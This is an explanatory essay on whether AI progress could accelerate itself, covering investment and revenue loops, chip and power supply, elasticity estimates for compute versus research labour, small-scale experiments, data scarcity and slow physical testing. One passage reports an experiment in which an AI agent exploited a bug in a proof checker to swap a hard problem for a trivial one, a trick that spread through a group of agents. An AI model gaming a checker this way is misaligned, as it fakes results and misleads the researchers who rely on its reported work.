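Investment can be added to the matrix in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies reinvest a constant share of what they earn, acceleration sustains itself when three terms add up to more than 1. The terms represent the software loop, spending on training compute and data, and spending on computing for research. Suppose that AI that is 1 percent better earns 1.2 percent more, and that 1 percent more training compute and data makes AI 0.5 percent better. The second term is then 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, even if AI does no research, so the other two only need to add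 up to more than 0.4.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only 5 percent automation in other fields, leads to a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. The eigenvalue alone doesn't determine how soon progress speeds up. A system with an eigenvalue of 1.1 could take decades to speed up noticeably if each round of improvement required building a new factory.

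### Chip design, factories and power

AI has begun to help with chip design. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a coming generation of Google's AI chips. This is still far from automating chip research, which Forethought expects to take longer than automating software research because specialists pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, the tasks are more varied and experiments must be done physically. Some hardware improvements also take longer than others to reach production. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design at once, while ASML's improved machines must be built and installed first.

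The supply of computing power is growing quickly, mostly through human effort. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It shipped about 65 percent more chips, and more powerful chips accounted for the rest of the increase.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips could generate was growing three- to fourfold. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by around 30 percent in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). When prices rise, an extra dollar of revenue buys less computing power, which weakens the economic loop.

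New chip factories take years to build, and the chips they make need electricity. The capacity of the data centres OpenAI uses grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Data centres use only about 1 percent of the world's electricity, but if their use doubled every year, it would exceed today's entire supply after seven years. In *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, Epoch AI judged that growth in chips and energy could feasibly continue until 2030, but named shortages of either among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

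Builders might shorten some of these delays before they have capable robots. *The industrial explosion* suggests that AI could first direct human workers, raising their productivity close to or above that of today's best workers. That would speed up construction by a moderate factor, until human limits prevented further gains.

### Has revenue started to pay for the chips?

In 2025, investors were still paying for much of the economic loop. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, spent about $9.7 billion that year and earned $4.5 billion. Running its models for customers cost $2.7 billion, which left $1.8 billion of its revenue towards the $4.1 billion it spent on computing for training. Investors covered the gap because they expected future revenue, so the loop depended on their confidence as well as on sales.

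A year later, sales could pay for the computing. Anthropic's revenue had reportedly reached a yearly rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). In the third quarter, the company spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, or close to $40 billion a year. This comparison makes Anthropic's finances look somewhat better than they are, because the company counts sales through cloud companies in full and has other costs, such as salaries.

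You and Bye report that the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Growth this fast usually ends when a market fills, but it might continue if each improvement in AI's abilities opens another market. If the AI industry's revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy. Growth may already be slowing a little. The combined rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took around four months to double again, but the reported figures are too uncertain to confirm a slowdown.

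Part of the loop inside a single company also depends on taking a larger share of the world's chips, which leaves less for other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's.

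Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and took up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold yearly growth in the industry's computing power would require spending to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would still reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

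### Software first, or chips and robots?

Those who expect the software loop to act first argue that its delays are short and that AI companies could easily automate it. The work is entirely virtual, and the companies already know their own workflows and can generate the training data themselves. They also have the strongest incentive to start with software, since it gives the quickest return. Forethought adds that even if AI learned to do software and chip research on the same day, software could improve several times before the first new chips arrived.

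According to 80,000 Hours, the people who expect the software loop to sustain itself come mostly from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science. They imagine an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Another camp, mostly economists, doubts that the software loop can sustain itself and expects chips, robots and reinvested revenue to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. This second camp can point to stronger historical evidence, because returns to research have been far higher in chips than in most fields.

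The slower camp's main example is *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. According to 80,000 Hours, its default settings start with AI that can do 10 percent of economically important tasks. World output then doubles within five years and is 30 times as large after fifteen, when it is growing by 50 percent a year. The model assumes a benevolent planner who chooses investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption. Real investors may be more cautious, and they can't count on capturing the benefits their investments bring to others.

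In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for the importance of the slower loops. They reason that researchers must not only solve abstract problems but also act independently, work with images and other kinds of information, and keep track of long projects. Erdil and Barnett conclude that once AI can do all of this, it can also do most other jobs, which are worth far more to the economy in total. Revenue from ordinary work would then matter more than automated research.

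That argument may be right about economic value, but it doesn't settle which loop starts first. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research the day training ends, whereas other businesses have to reorganise around it first. The argument also depends on AI's abilities being fairly even, so it would not hold in the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

The two camps could both be right, at different times. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then stalls, after which the hardware loops drive progress, slowly at first and then extremely fast. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories so much faster that the hardware loops take over without a noticeable pause. A third, gradual scenario has no software explosion.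 Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates only as AI and robots take over chip production.

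## Can better researchers make up for a fixed supply of experimental compute?

A software explosion would have to run on chips that already exist, and AI researchers would need those chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Nobody can reliably work out on paper whether a change to a neural network will improve it, so researchers usually have to train one model with the change and another without it. If the number of researchers grows a millionfold while the supply of chips for these tests stays the same, most new ideas may have to wait to be tested.

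Research on optimisers shows why the tests matter. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training. Researchers have reported large compute savings from replacing AdamW, the dominant optimiser. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers and found much smaller gains. Many of the reported savings came from poorly chosen settings and disappeared in a fair comparison. The rankings also changed often during training, so stopping a test early could have led researchers to choose the wrong optimiser.

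### How companies divide their research compute

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only 9.6 percent of this went to the final training runs of models the company released. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips often sit idle while researchers fix errors or wait between runs.

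OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion could have paid for at most 900 experiments that each cost 1 percent as much as the year's final runs combined. The 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would have had to share those experiments.

AI systems that do research also compete with experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They know of no published figure for the share itself.

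The supply of chips is not fixed. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Researchers hold the supply fixed in their models to see what software could achieve alone.

### A formula for replacing chips with thought

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula. For AI research, it can be written as:

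R = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- R is research effort, as before.
- K is experimental compute.
- L is research labour, which here includes AI systems as well as people.
- α is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.
- ρ determines how well one input can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits research.

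Tom Davidson uses this formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to state what he considers the best objection to a software explosion. Davidson sets today's compute and labour to 1, gives them equal weights and treats R as the pace of progress compared with today's. Suppose ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1. As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains:

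R = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2^5 = 32

Even unlimited researchers could then make progress only 32 times as fast as today. Other values of ρ give very different ceilings:

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
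| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

With ten times the labour, progress is 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast in every row. We would therefore learn little from the early speedup about where the ceiling is.

The ceilings also depend on the assumption of equal weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, the ceiling for a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8. Duplicated work also lowers the ceiling. With equal weights and λ at 0.5, a 32-fold increase in effort makes progress only 5.7 times as fast.

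Progress would not stay at the ceiling, either, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when a fully automated laboratory with fixed compute could still accelerate without limit:

- If σ is above 1, the returns to research effort, r, must exceed 1, as in a model without compute.
- If σ equals 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − α). With a weight of two-thirds on compute, r must be above 3, which is why Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction divided their estimates by three.
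- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

These conditions concern growth without limit. A σ slightly below 1 still allows a large temporary burst, as the row for −0.1 shows.

### What four AI companies bought

To estimate σ for AI research, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to prices. Suppose compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. A company that wants the most research for its money should then use σ percent more compute per researcher. The two economists collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, from these sources:

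- **Staff:** PitchBook, a business database, which does not separate researchers from other employees.
- **Wages:** financial statements from DeepMind and OpenAI for some years, and job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest.
- **Compute prices:** rental prices for the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for performance.
- **Training compute:** Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by company and year.
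- **Research compute:** one-third of training compute in every case, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The baseline version of the model combines researchers with compute and gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers could easily replace compute. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so it uses the number of such experiments a company can run instead of its compute. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

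The same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training runs grow 100-fold, and a company uses 100 times as much compute per researcher. In the baseline version, a tenfold fall in price leads to a 100-fold increase in use, so σ is 2. In the second version, each experiment needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many experiments per researcher as before, so σ is 0 because it has not replaced any of the more expensive experiments with researchers.

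Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data:

| Data | σ when compute is the input | σ when large experiments are the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of 1. It is too close to 1 to rule out a true value of 1, and with equal weights it would put the ceiling at about 300 times today's pace. Still, one change in how they calculated prices moved the estimate from substitutes to complements.

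Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. The baseline has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changes σ drastically, which should not happen if the baseline is correct. They also warn that the number of companies is small, that the data are unreliable, and that something else may have driven both wages and the use of compute. A check designed to address that last problem gave similar results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

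The assumption about research compute is probably the weakest part. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could make the second estimate badly wrong. By fixing the ratio, they effectively assumed that the number of large experiments never changed. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that OpenAI's other research computing in 2024 cost more than nine times as much as its final training runs, rather than the third that Whitfill and Wu assumed. The news report may have counted many experiments as training, which could explain part of the gap.

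Critics found other problems. One calculated that the data imply OpenAI spent about $30 million on research computing in 2023 and 2024 combined, although it spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Another doubted that AI companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips, because hiring quickly is difficult and large buyers may get discounts. The model also treats all researchers as equally fast and capable, so it can't show whether better researchers need fewer experiments.

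### Do better algorithms make room for more experiments?

Davidson argues that compute matters only because it is used to run experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If models become twice as efficient to train, a laboratory can run twice as many tests at a given level of capability with the same compute. Experiments and AI researchers, the two inputs to research, then both grow during a software explosion. If efficiency helps experiments as much as it helps AI researchers, acceleration only requires r to exceed 1, whatever the value of σ.

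This reply counts against the baseline version of the model and also affects the baseline estimate. If algorithms in the invented example became ten times as efficient, effective compute would be 100 times cheaper and the company would use 1,000 times as much of it per researcher, so σ would be 1.5 instead of 2.

In the version with large experiments, a company that doubles its efficiency will normally train a more capable model on the same chips. An experiment that uses 1 percent as much compute as this new model then needs as many chips as before, so the company can't run more experiments. The limit loosens only if the company instead uses the efficiency gain to train an equally capable model on fewer chips. It could then run more experiments and more AI researchers for a while, but the researchers would not become smarter.

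Davidson answers that large experiments can't be that important. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. Yet algorithms kept improving at their usual pace. But the world total may be the wrong measure, because a company that expands its research computing as fast as its largest training run can keep running the same number of large experiments, and a few such companies may produce most of the important advances.

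### Are estimates from factories any use?

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for ordinary industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. An estimate for US manufacturing, −0.4, would limit AI progress to about six times today's pace. Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these estimates to AI research. Most of the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods are also closer to 0, possibly because businesses invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work this way in days or weeks.

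These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they don't show that the true value is higher. A formula applied so far outside its data can err in either direction. The long-run evidence also comes from economies in which capital kept growing, so we can learn little from it about a huge increase in labour alone.

The studies of ordinary industries also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much progress would speed up if a company's researchers were all as good as its best employee instead of all as good as its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six, which is slightly more than the manufacturing estimate would allow even with unlimited talent. This suggests that ρ is above −0.4 for AI research, but it is only a guess by eight people.

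Davidson also estimates ρ by working backwards from the maximum possible speed-up. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he doubts that the limit is below thirtyfold, since they could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. With equal weights, this puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling.

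Another reply is that developers need only one way around the shortage of compute. They might get large gains from better tools around a finished model, for example, or from training data that AI systems generate themselves. Progress is therefore less likely to stop completely. But the improvements that need the least compute to test can also run out soonest, as with the low-level routines that can at most double in efficiency.

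Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a very large software explosion despite the limits on compute. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware. He expects a shortage of compute to matter little at first, but thinks it may matter a great deal after a few orders of magnitude of progress.

### How well do small experiments predict large ones?

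If a test at one-thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size one, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this gain in their second version as a constant multiplier and show that it does not change the conditions for an explosion. To keep up with a growing AI workforce, researchers would have to learn to rely on ever smaller experiments.

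Researchers can use small models to predict some results of large ones very accurately. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a formula to small models of particle-physics data and used it to predict the training loss (a measure of error) of five larger ones to within 1 percent. The largest used 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a language model with 67 billion parameters whose developers predicted its performance from models that used a thousandth of the compute. It also warns that small experiments can't establish by themselves that their results will carry over, so someone has to check them at a larger scale.

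These successes concern a single method as it is scaled up. It is harder to find out which of two methods will be better at full size, because a small advantage can disappear as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* found that the speedup from even the best alternatives to AdamW shrank with model size, to only 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. But Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, kept a speedup of about 1.4-fold for three optimisers from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted settings to the size of the model, including the learning rate, which controls the size of each change during training. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly vanished. So some results from small experiments may seem to fail in larger models only because researchers carry the settings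 over badly, a problem that better researchers could solve without many more chips.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about very small models in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Earlier work had found that models below about 100 million parameters were unreliable guides to larger ones. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested their predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, they found no usable pattern. With 64, a rough pattern appeared, and with 256 it became accurate. The smallest models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

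This much tuning is tedious but cheap. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one chip, so 256 runs would cost less than $800 at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for renting a more powerful chip. AI systems could do it without tiring. As a test, Lourie and colleagues used small models to decide where to place one component of the transformer, and found the arrangement that works better as models grow. The field had taken years to settle that question. But their largest model was tiny by commercial standards, and they found that small errors add up when researchers try to predict exact losses at larger sizes. They expect research on data to need different methods.

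Small experiments do not always predict which training data will work best for large models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses more than 20,000 training runs to compare how small and large models rank different mixtures of training data. With standard learning rates, the correlation between the rankings was below 0.75, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The researchers raised it substantially, without using more compute, by training the small models at much lower learning rates.

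Better researchers may still need a lot of compute to test the most valuable ideas. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale tend to need the most compute to find and confirm. One example is the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale.

### Saving compute by stopping early

Researchers can also save compute by abandoning a training run once it looks unpromising. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can make that judgement. They showed 11 models the first 20 percent of each of 682 real training runs, with a description and some of the code, and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 is a perfect forecast, the best language model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves, and a program that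 only extrapolates curves scored 0.62. On the noisier curves from reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13.

In another test, the runs in each pair differed by a code change that took effect only after the first 20 percent of the run. Given a description of the change, the two strongest models correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead when the prediction was made was right in only 46 percent of pairs. This is direct evidence that knowledge can replace some computing, because the early curves did not show which run would do better.

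When Zhao and colleagues used one model's forecasts to choose which runs to continue, they needed 33.5 and 42.6 percent less training compute than if they had kept the current leaders. Savings of that size would allow 1.5 to 1.7 times as many experiments on the same chips, but the AI workforce might grow a thousandfold in the meantime. None of the methods reliably predicted which runs would fail, and all did much worse on runs with sparse records.

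### An experiment that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. If researchers with small budgets find nearly as many improvements as those with large ones, a shortage of compute should matter less in a software explosion. They also want to test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Only a few companies could run this second experiment at the largest scale, and the results would still depend on having a good model of research.

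Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both compute and labour at random across teams. This would be expensive, so they propose using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Such a survey could show which input is scarcer today, but little about the ceiling. With equal weights, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 41 percent if there is no ceiling and by 40 percent if the ceiling is 32 times the current speed, a difference too small for any manager to notice. With a thousand times the labour, progress would be 32 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second. Trammell's proposed test with ever larger groups of AI agents could cover that range if the experimenters also kept the compute for experiments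 fixed.

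## Do data and slow physical experiments hold the loops back?

Some facts can only be learned by observation, however fast researchers think. A million digital chemists could reason for a year about whether a new drug damages the liver, but they wouldn't know until they had tested it on cells, animals and people. If AI progress depends on such facts, the feedback loops may run only as fast as observation allows, however many researchers the chips can support.

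Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern model could discover if its developers had trained it on just as much text, but only on science from before Newton. They think it is highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. But a good enough thinker could invent calculus at a desk, so the example supports the objection only for gaps like electromagnetism, which took experiments with magnets and wires to discover.

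### How much text is left?

Language models have learned most of what they know from text that people wrote, and that supply is finite. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80 percent chance that language models would begin using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

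This revised their 2022 forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than collections of books and papers, which made the estimated stock five times as large. Models also turned out to learn from several passes through the same text, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

Even a tenfold error in the stock of text would move the date by only a few years, because demand grows so quickly. Under Chinchilla scaling, data grows in step with model size, and training compute is proportional to their product. A hundred times the compute therefore requires ten times the text. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold growth, demand for text doubles every year, so ten times as much text would last only another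 3.3 years.

More recent work still expects a shortage. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, new internet data will appear too slowly to keep AI improving even at today's pace. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) estimates that the available text is about a tenth of what the next generation of leading models would ideally use. Much less text is available in some languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets.

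Developers can get more out of the text they have. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random words from small models during training, which made the models less likely to memorise their text. This helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. If demand for text doubles every year, a gain of that size would cover four and a half months of growth.

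Rewriting the text may help more. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on only 5 billion tokens of natural text. More than three passes through this text made the largest model worse. The researchers then had a model of the same size, trained on the same text, rewrite the documents as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists and mathematical explanations. Models trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites outperformed both the best model trained on originals alone and the model that had written the rewrites.

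A model can therefore help train a better one without anyone collecting new text. Rewriting helps the next model learn more from what people have already recorded, but it adds no new observations.

Developers also buy data made for a purpose. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Snorkel AI moved from selling labelling tools to selling finished datasets. Its revenue rose 18-fold in a year.

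The shortage of text mainly threatens progress that comes from more chips. On a fixed stock of chips, a training run can process only about as much text as before, so a software explosion would not need ever more text. It might need ever better data if most past software progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text looks like a one-time gain, while AI could help produce the more specialised material that developers use after pretraining. They also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has come from getting more out of the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

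### Learning from checkable answers

Much of that specialised material comes from models' own attempts at problems. A model tries a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to use the approaches that worked. Nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy. That matters more as models improve, because people may struggle to give useful demonstrations to a system more capable than they are.

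Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 100. A thousand attempts then give it ten correct solutions to learn from. Checking all thousand attempts one after another takes 17 minutes if each check takes a second, and 83 years if each check takes a month in a laboratory.

Errors in the check matter too. If it accepts 2 percent of the wrong solutions, about 20 of them pass alongside the 10 correct ones, so two-thirds of the model's examples are wrong.

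Mathematics and programming offer fast, fairly reliable checks. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a computer verifies every step. Software tests can show within seconds whether a program gives the right output. In biology, Chan and colleagues expect progress to depend more on real-world feedback, which can be slower, noisier or more expensive. Strategy is even harder to check, because a company can't try the same merger a thousand times, and if the merger succeeds, the plan may not be the reason.

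The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training on AI-generated data is risky where answers are hard to verify, as in strategic planning or forming scientific hypotheses. Errors can compound from one generation of models to the next, a process called model collapse. Developers might train separate models to check the answers, but this remains largely theoretical.

Results from 2026 show how fast AI can work when its output is easy to check. Genewein and colleagues list a proof in Lean of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speedups, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean. AI also translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks.

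Even an automatic check can be flawed. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. If the researchers had been training the agents on accepted proofs, they would have taught them to cheat.

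### How AI research could accelerate without the economy

If AI improves fastest where checking is cheap, it may become much better at AI research without becoming much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The arrows below mean "improves":

- Better algorithms → narrow capabilities → AI research → better algorithms, and round again.
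- Better algorithms → broad capabilities → economic output.

The first line is a loop, so gains can build on themselves. The second has no arrow back, so broad capabilities improve only as far as better algorithms help them. If each improvement in algorithms helps broad capabilities less than the last, AI research can accelerate while broad progress slows.

In the following invented example, each tenfold improvement in algorithms makes algorithmic progress 26 percent faster, but a given percentage improvement then benefits broad capabilities 30 percent less.

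| Improvement in algorithms | Growth rate of algorithms (start = 100) | Benefit to broad capabilities of a 1% gain (start = 100) | Growth rate of broad capabilities (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10-fold | 126 | 70 | 88 |
| 100-fold | 158 | 49 | 78 |
| 1,000-fold | 200 | 34 | 68 |

As before, algorithmic progress sustains its own acceleration if a 1 percent improvement raises its yearly gain by more than 1 percent. Suppose a 1 percent improvement raises the yearly gain by E percent and changes the benefit to broad capabilities by q percent, where q is negative if the benefit shrinks. Broad capabilities accelerate only if E + q is above 1. In the table, E is 1.1 and q is about −0.15, so the sum is about 0.95 and broad capabilities do not accelerate.

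Cunningham and colleagues suggest that q could be negative because of data. Scaling up existing methods might be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but not at practical work for which good data is scarce. Optimising algorithms is a well-defined task, and computers often do well at such tasks already. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

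The two kinds of capability are partly linked. Much of mathematics and programming can also be checked quickly, so even a narrow acceleration would affect parts of the economy. It might also spread to fields where data is scarce. For example, an AI system trying to do well on benchmarks could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning on the job, which would help those fields most.

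### Getting more from slow experiments

More intelligent researchers could choose experiments better, run many at once and replace some with simulations. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, and nobody knows which. Each test takes a month and can use a single compound or a mixture, and the bacteria die if the right compound is in the dish.

| Method | Dishes needed | Months needed |
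|---|---|---|
| Test one compound after another | About 512 on average | About 512 |
| Each month, test half of the remaining compounds together | 10 | 10 |
| Test every compound separately, all at once | 1,024 | 1 |
| Test ten well-chosen mixtures at once | 10 | 1 |

To choose the ten mixtures, the researchers number the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits. The first dish gets every compound whose first digit is 1, the second dish every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The right compound's number has a 1 for each dish in which the bacteria die and a 0 for each dish in which they survive.

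Good planning and parallel work cut the search from about 43 years to one month. But each dish gives only a yes or a no, which at best halves the possibilities. Without some prior knowledge of the compounds, no researcher, however intelligent, could guarantee an answer with fewer than ten dishes. No one could get the result before the month was up, either. Real experiments are also more complicated, because several compounds may work, mixtures can interact and measurements contain errors.

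Simulation can avoid the wait for physical experiments altogether. Genewein and colleagues point out that more computing power brings more data wherever a good enough simulator exists. But nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather precisely over long periods. A simulator also works out the consequences of its builders' assumptions, so someone still has to check those assumptions against nature.

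Robots could run more experiments at once and work through the night, but they can't make cells divide faster or speed up a chemical reaction that has to run at a given temperature. Robots are also hard to train because they have had no equivalent of the internet to learn from. Developers have started to train them on recordings of people instead. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, reports that one company used more than a million hours of human video and another turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots.

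Much work can remain after AI speeds up one step, as a clinical example shows. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York worked with Snorkel AI on a model that searches medical records for patients with HER2-positive cancer, which responds to particular drugs. Experts wrote eight rules for classifying the records and labelled 3,200 records by hand to check the results. According to 姚, the model classified patients with 93 percent accuracy, and the hospital now uses it to find participants for clinical trials quickly.

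Doctors still have to treat the participants and wait to see what happens. If a trial spent one year finding patients and three years following them, even instant recruitment would shorten it by only a quarter. To save more time, researchers would have to find an earlier sign that the treatment works, and showing that the sign is reliable could take years of following patients.

### Do institutions set the pace?

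Some of the delay in medicine comes from biology, and some comes from medicine's rules and organisations. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

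Kapoor and colleagues reject the idea that superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles, but they also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They agree, for example, that clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks, even if AI finds new drugs faster. They think the next step is to ask whether drug testing could become faster, perhaps with computer simulations or different regulatory procedures.

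This means the speed limit they describe is partly changeable, because a government can change an approval procedure even though it can't change how fast a tumour grows. Superhuman AI could help design better procedures, but people would still have to agree to them, and some of the rules exist because faster testing has hurt patients.

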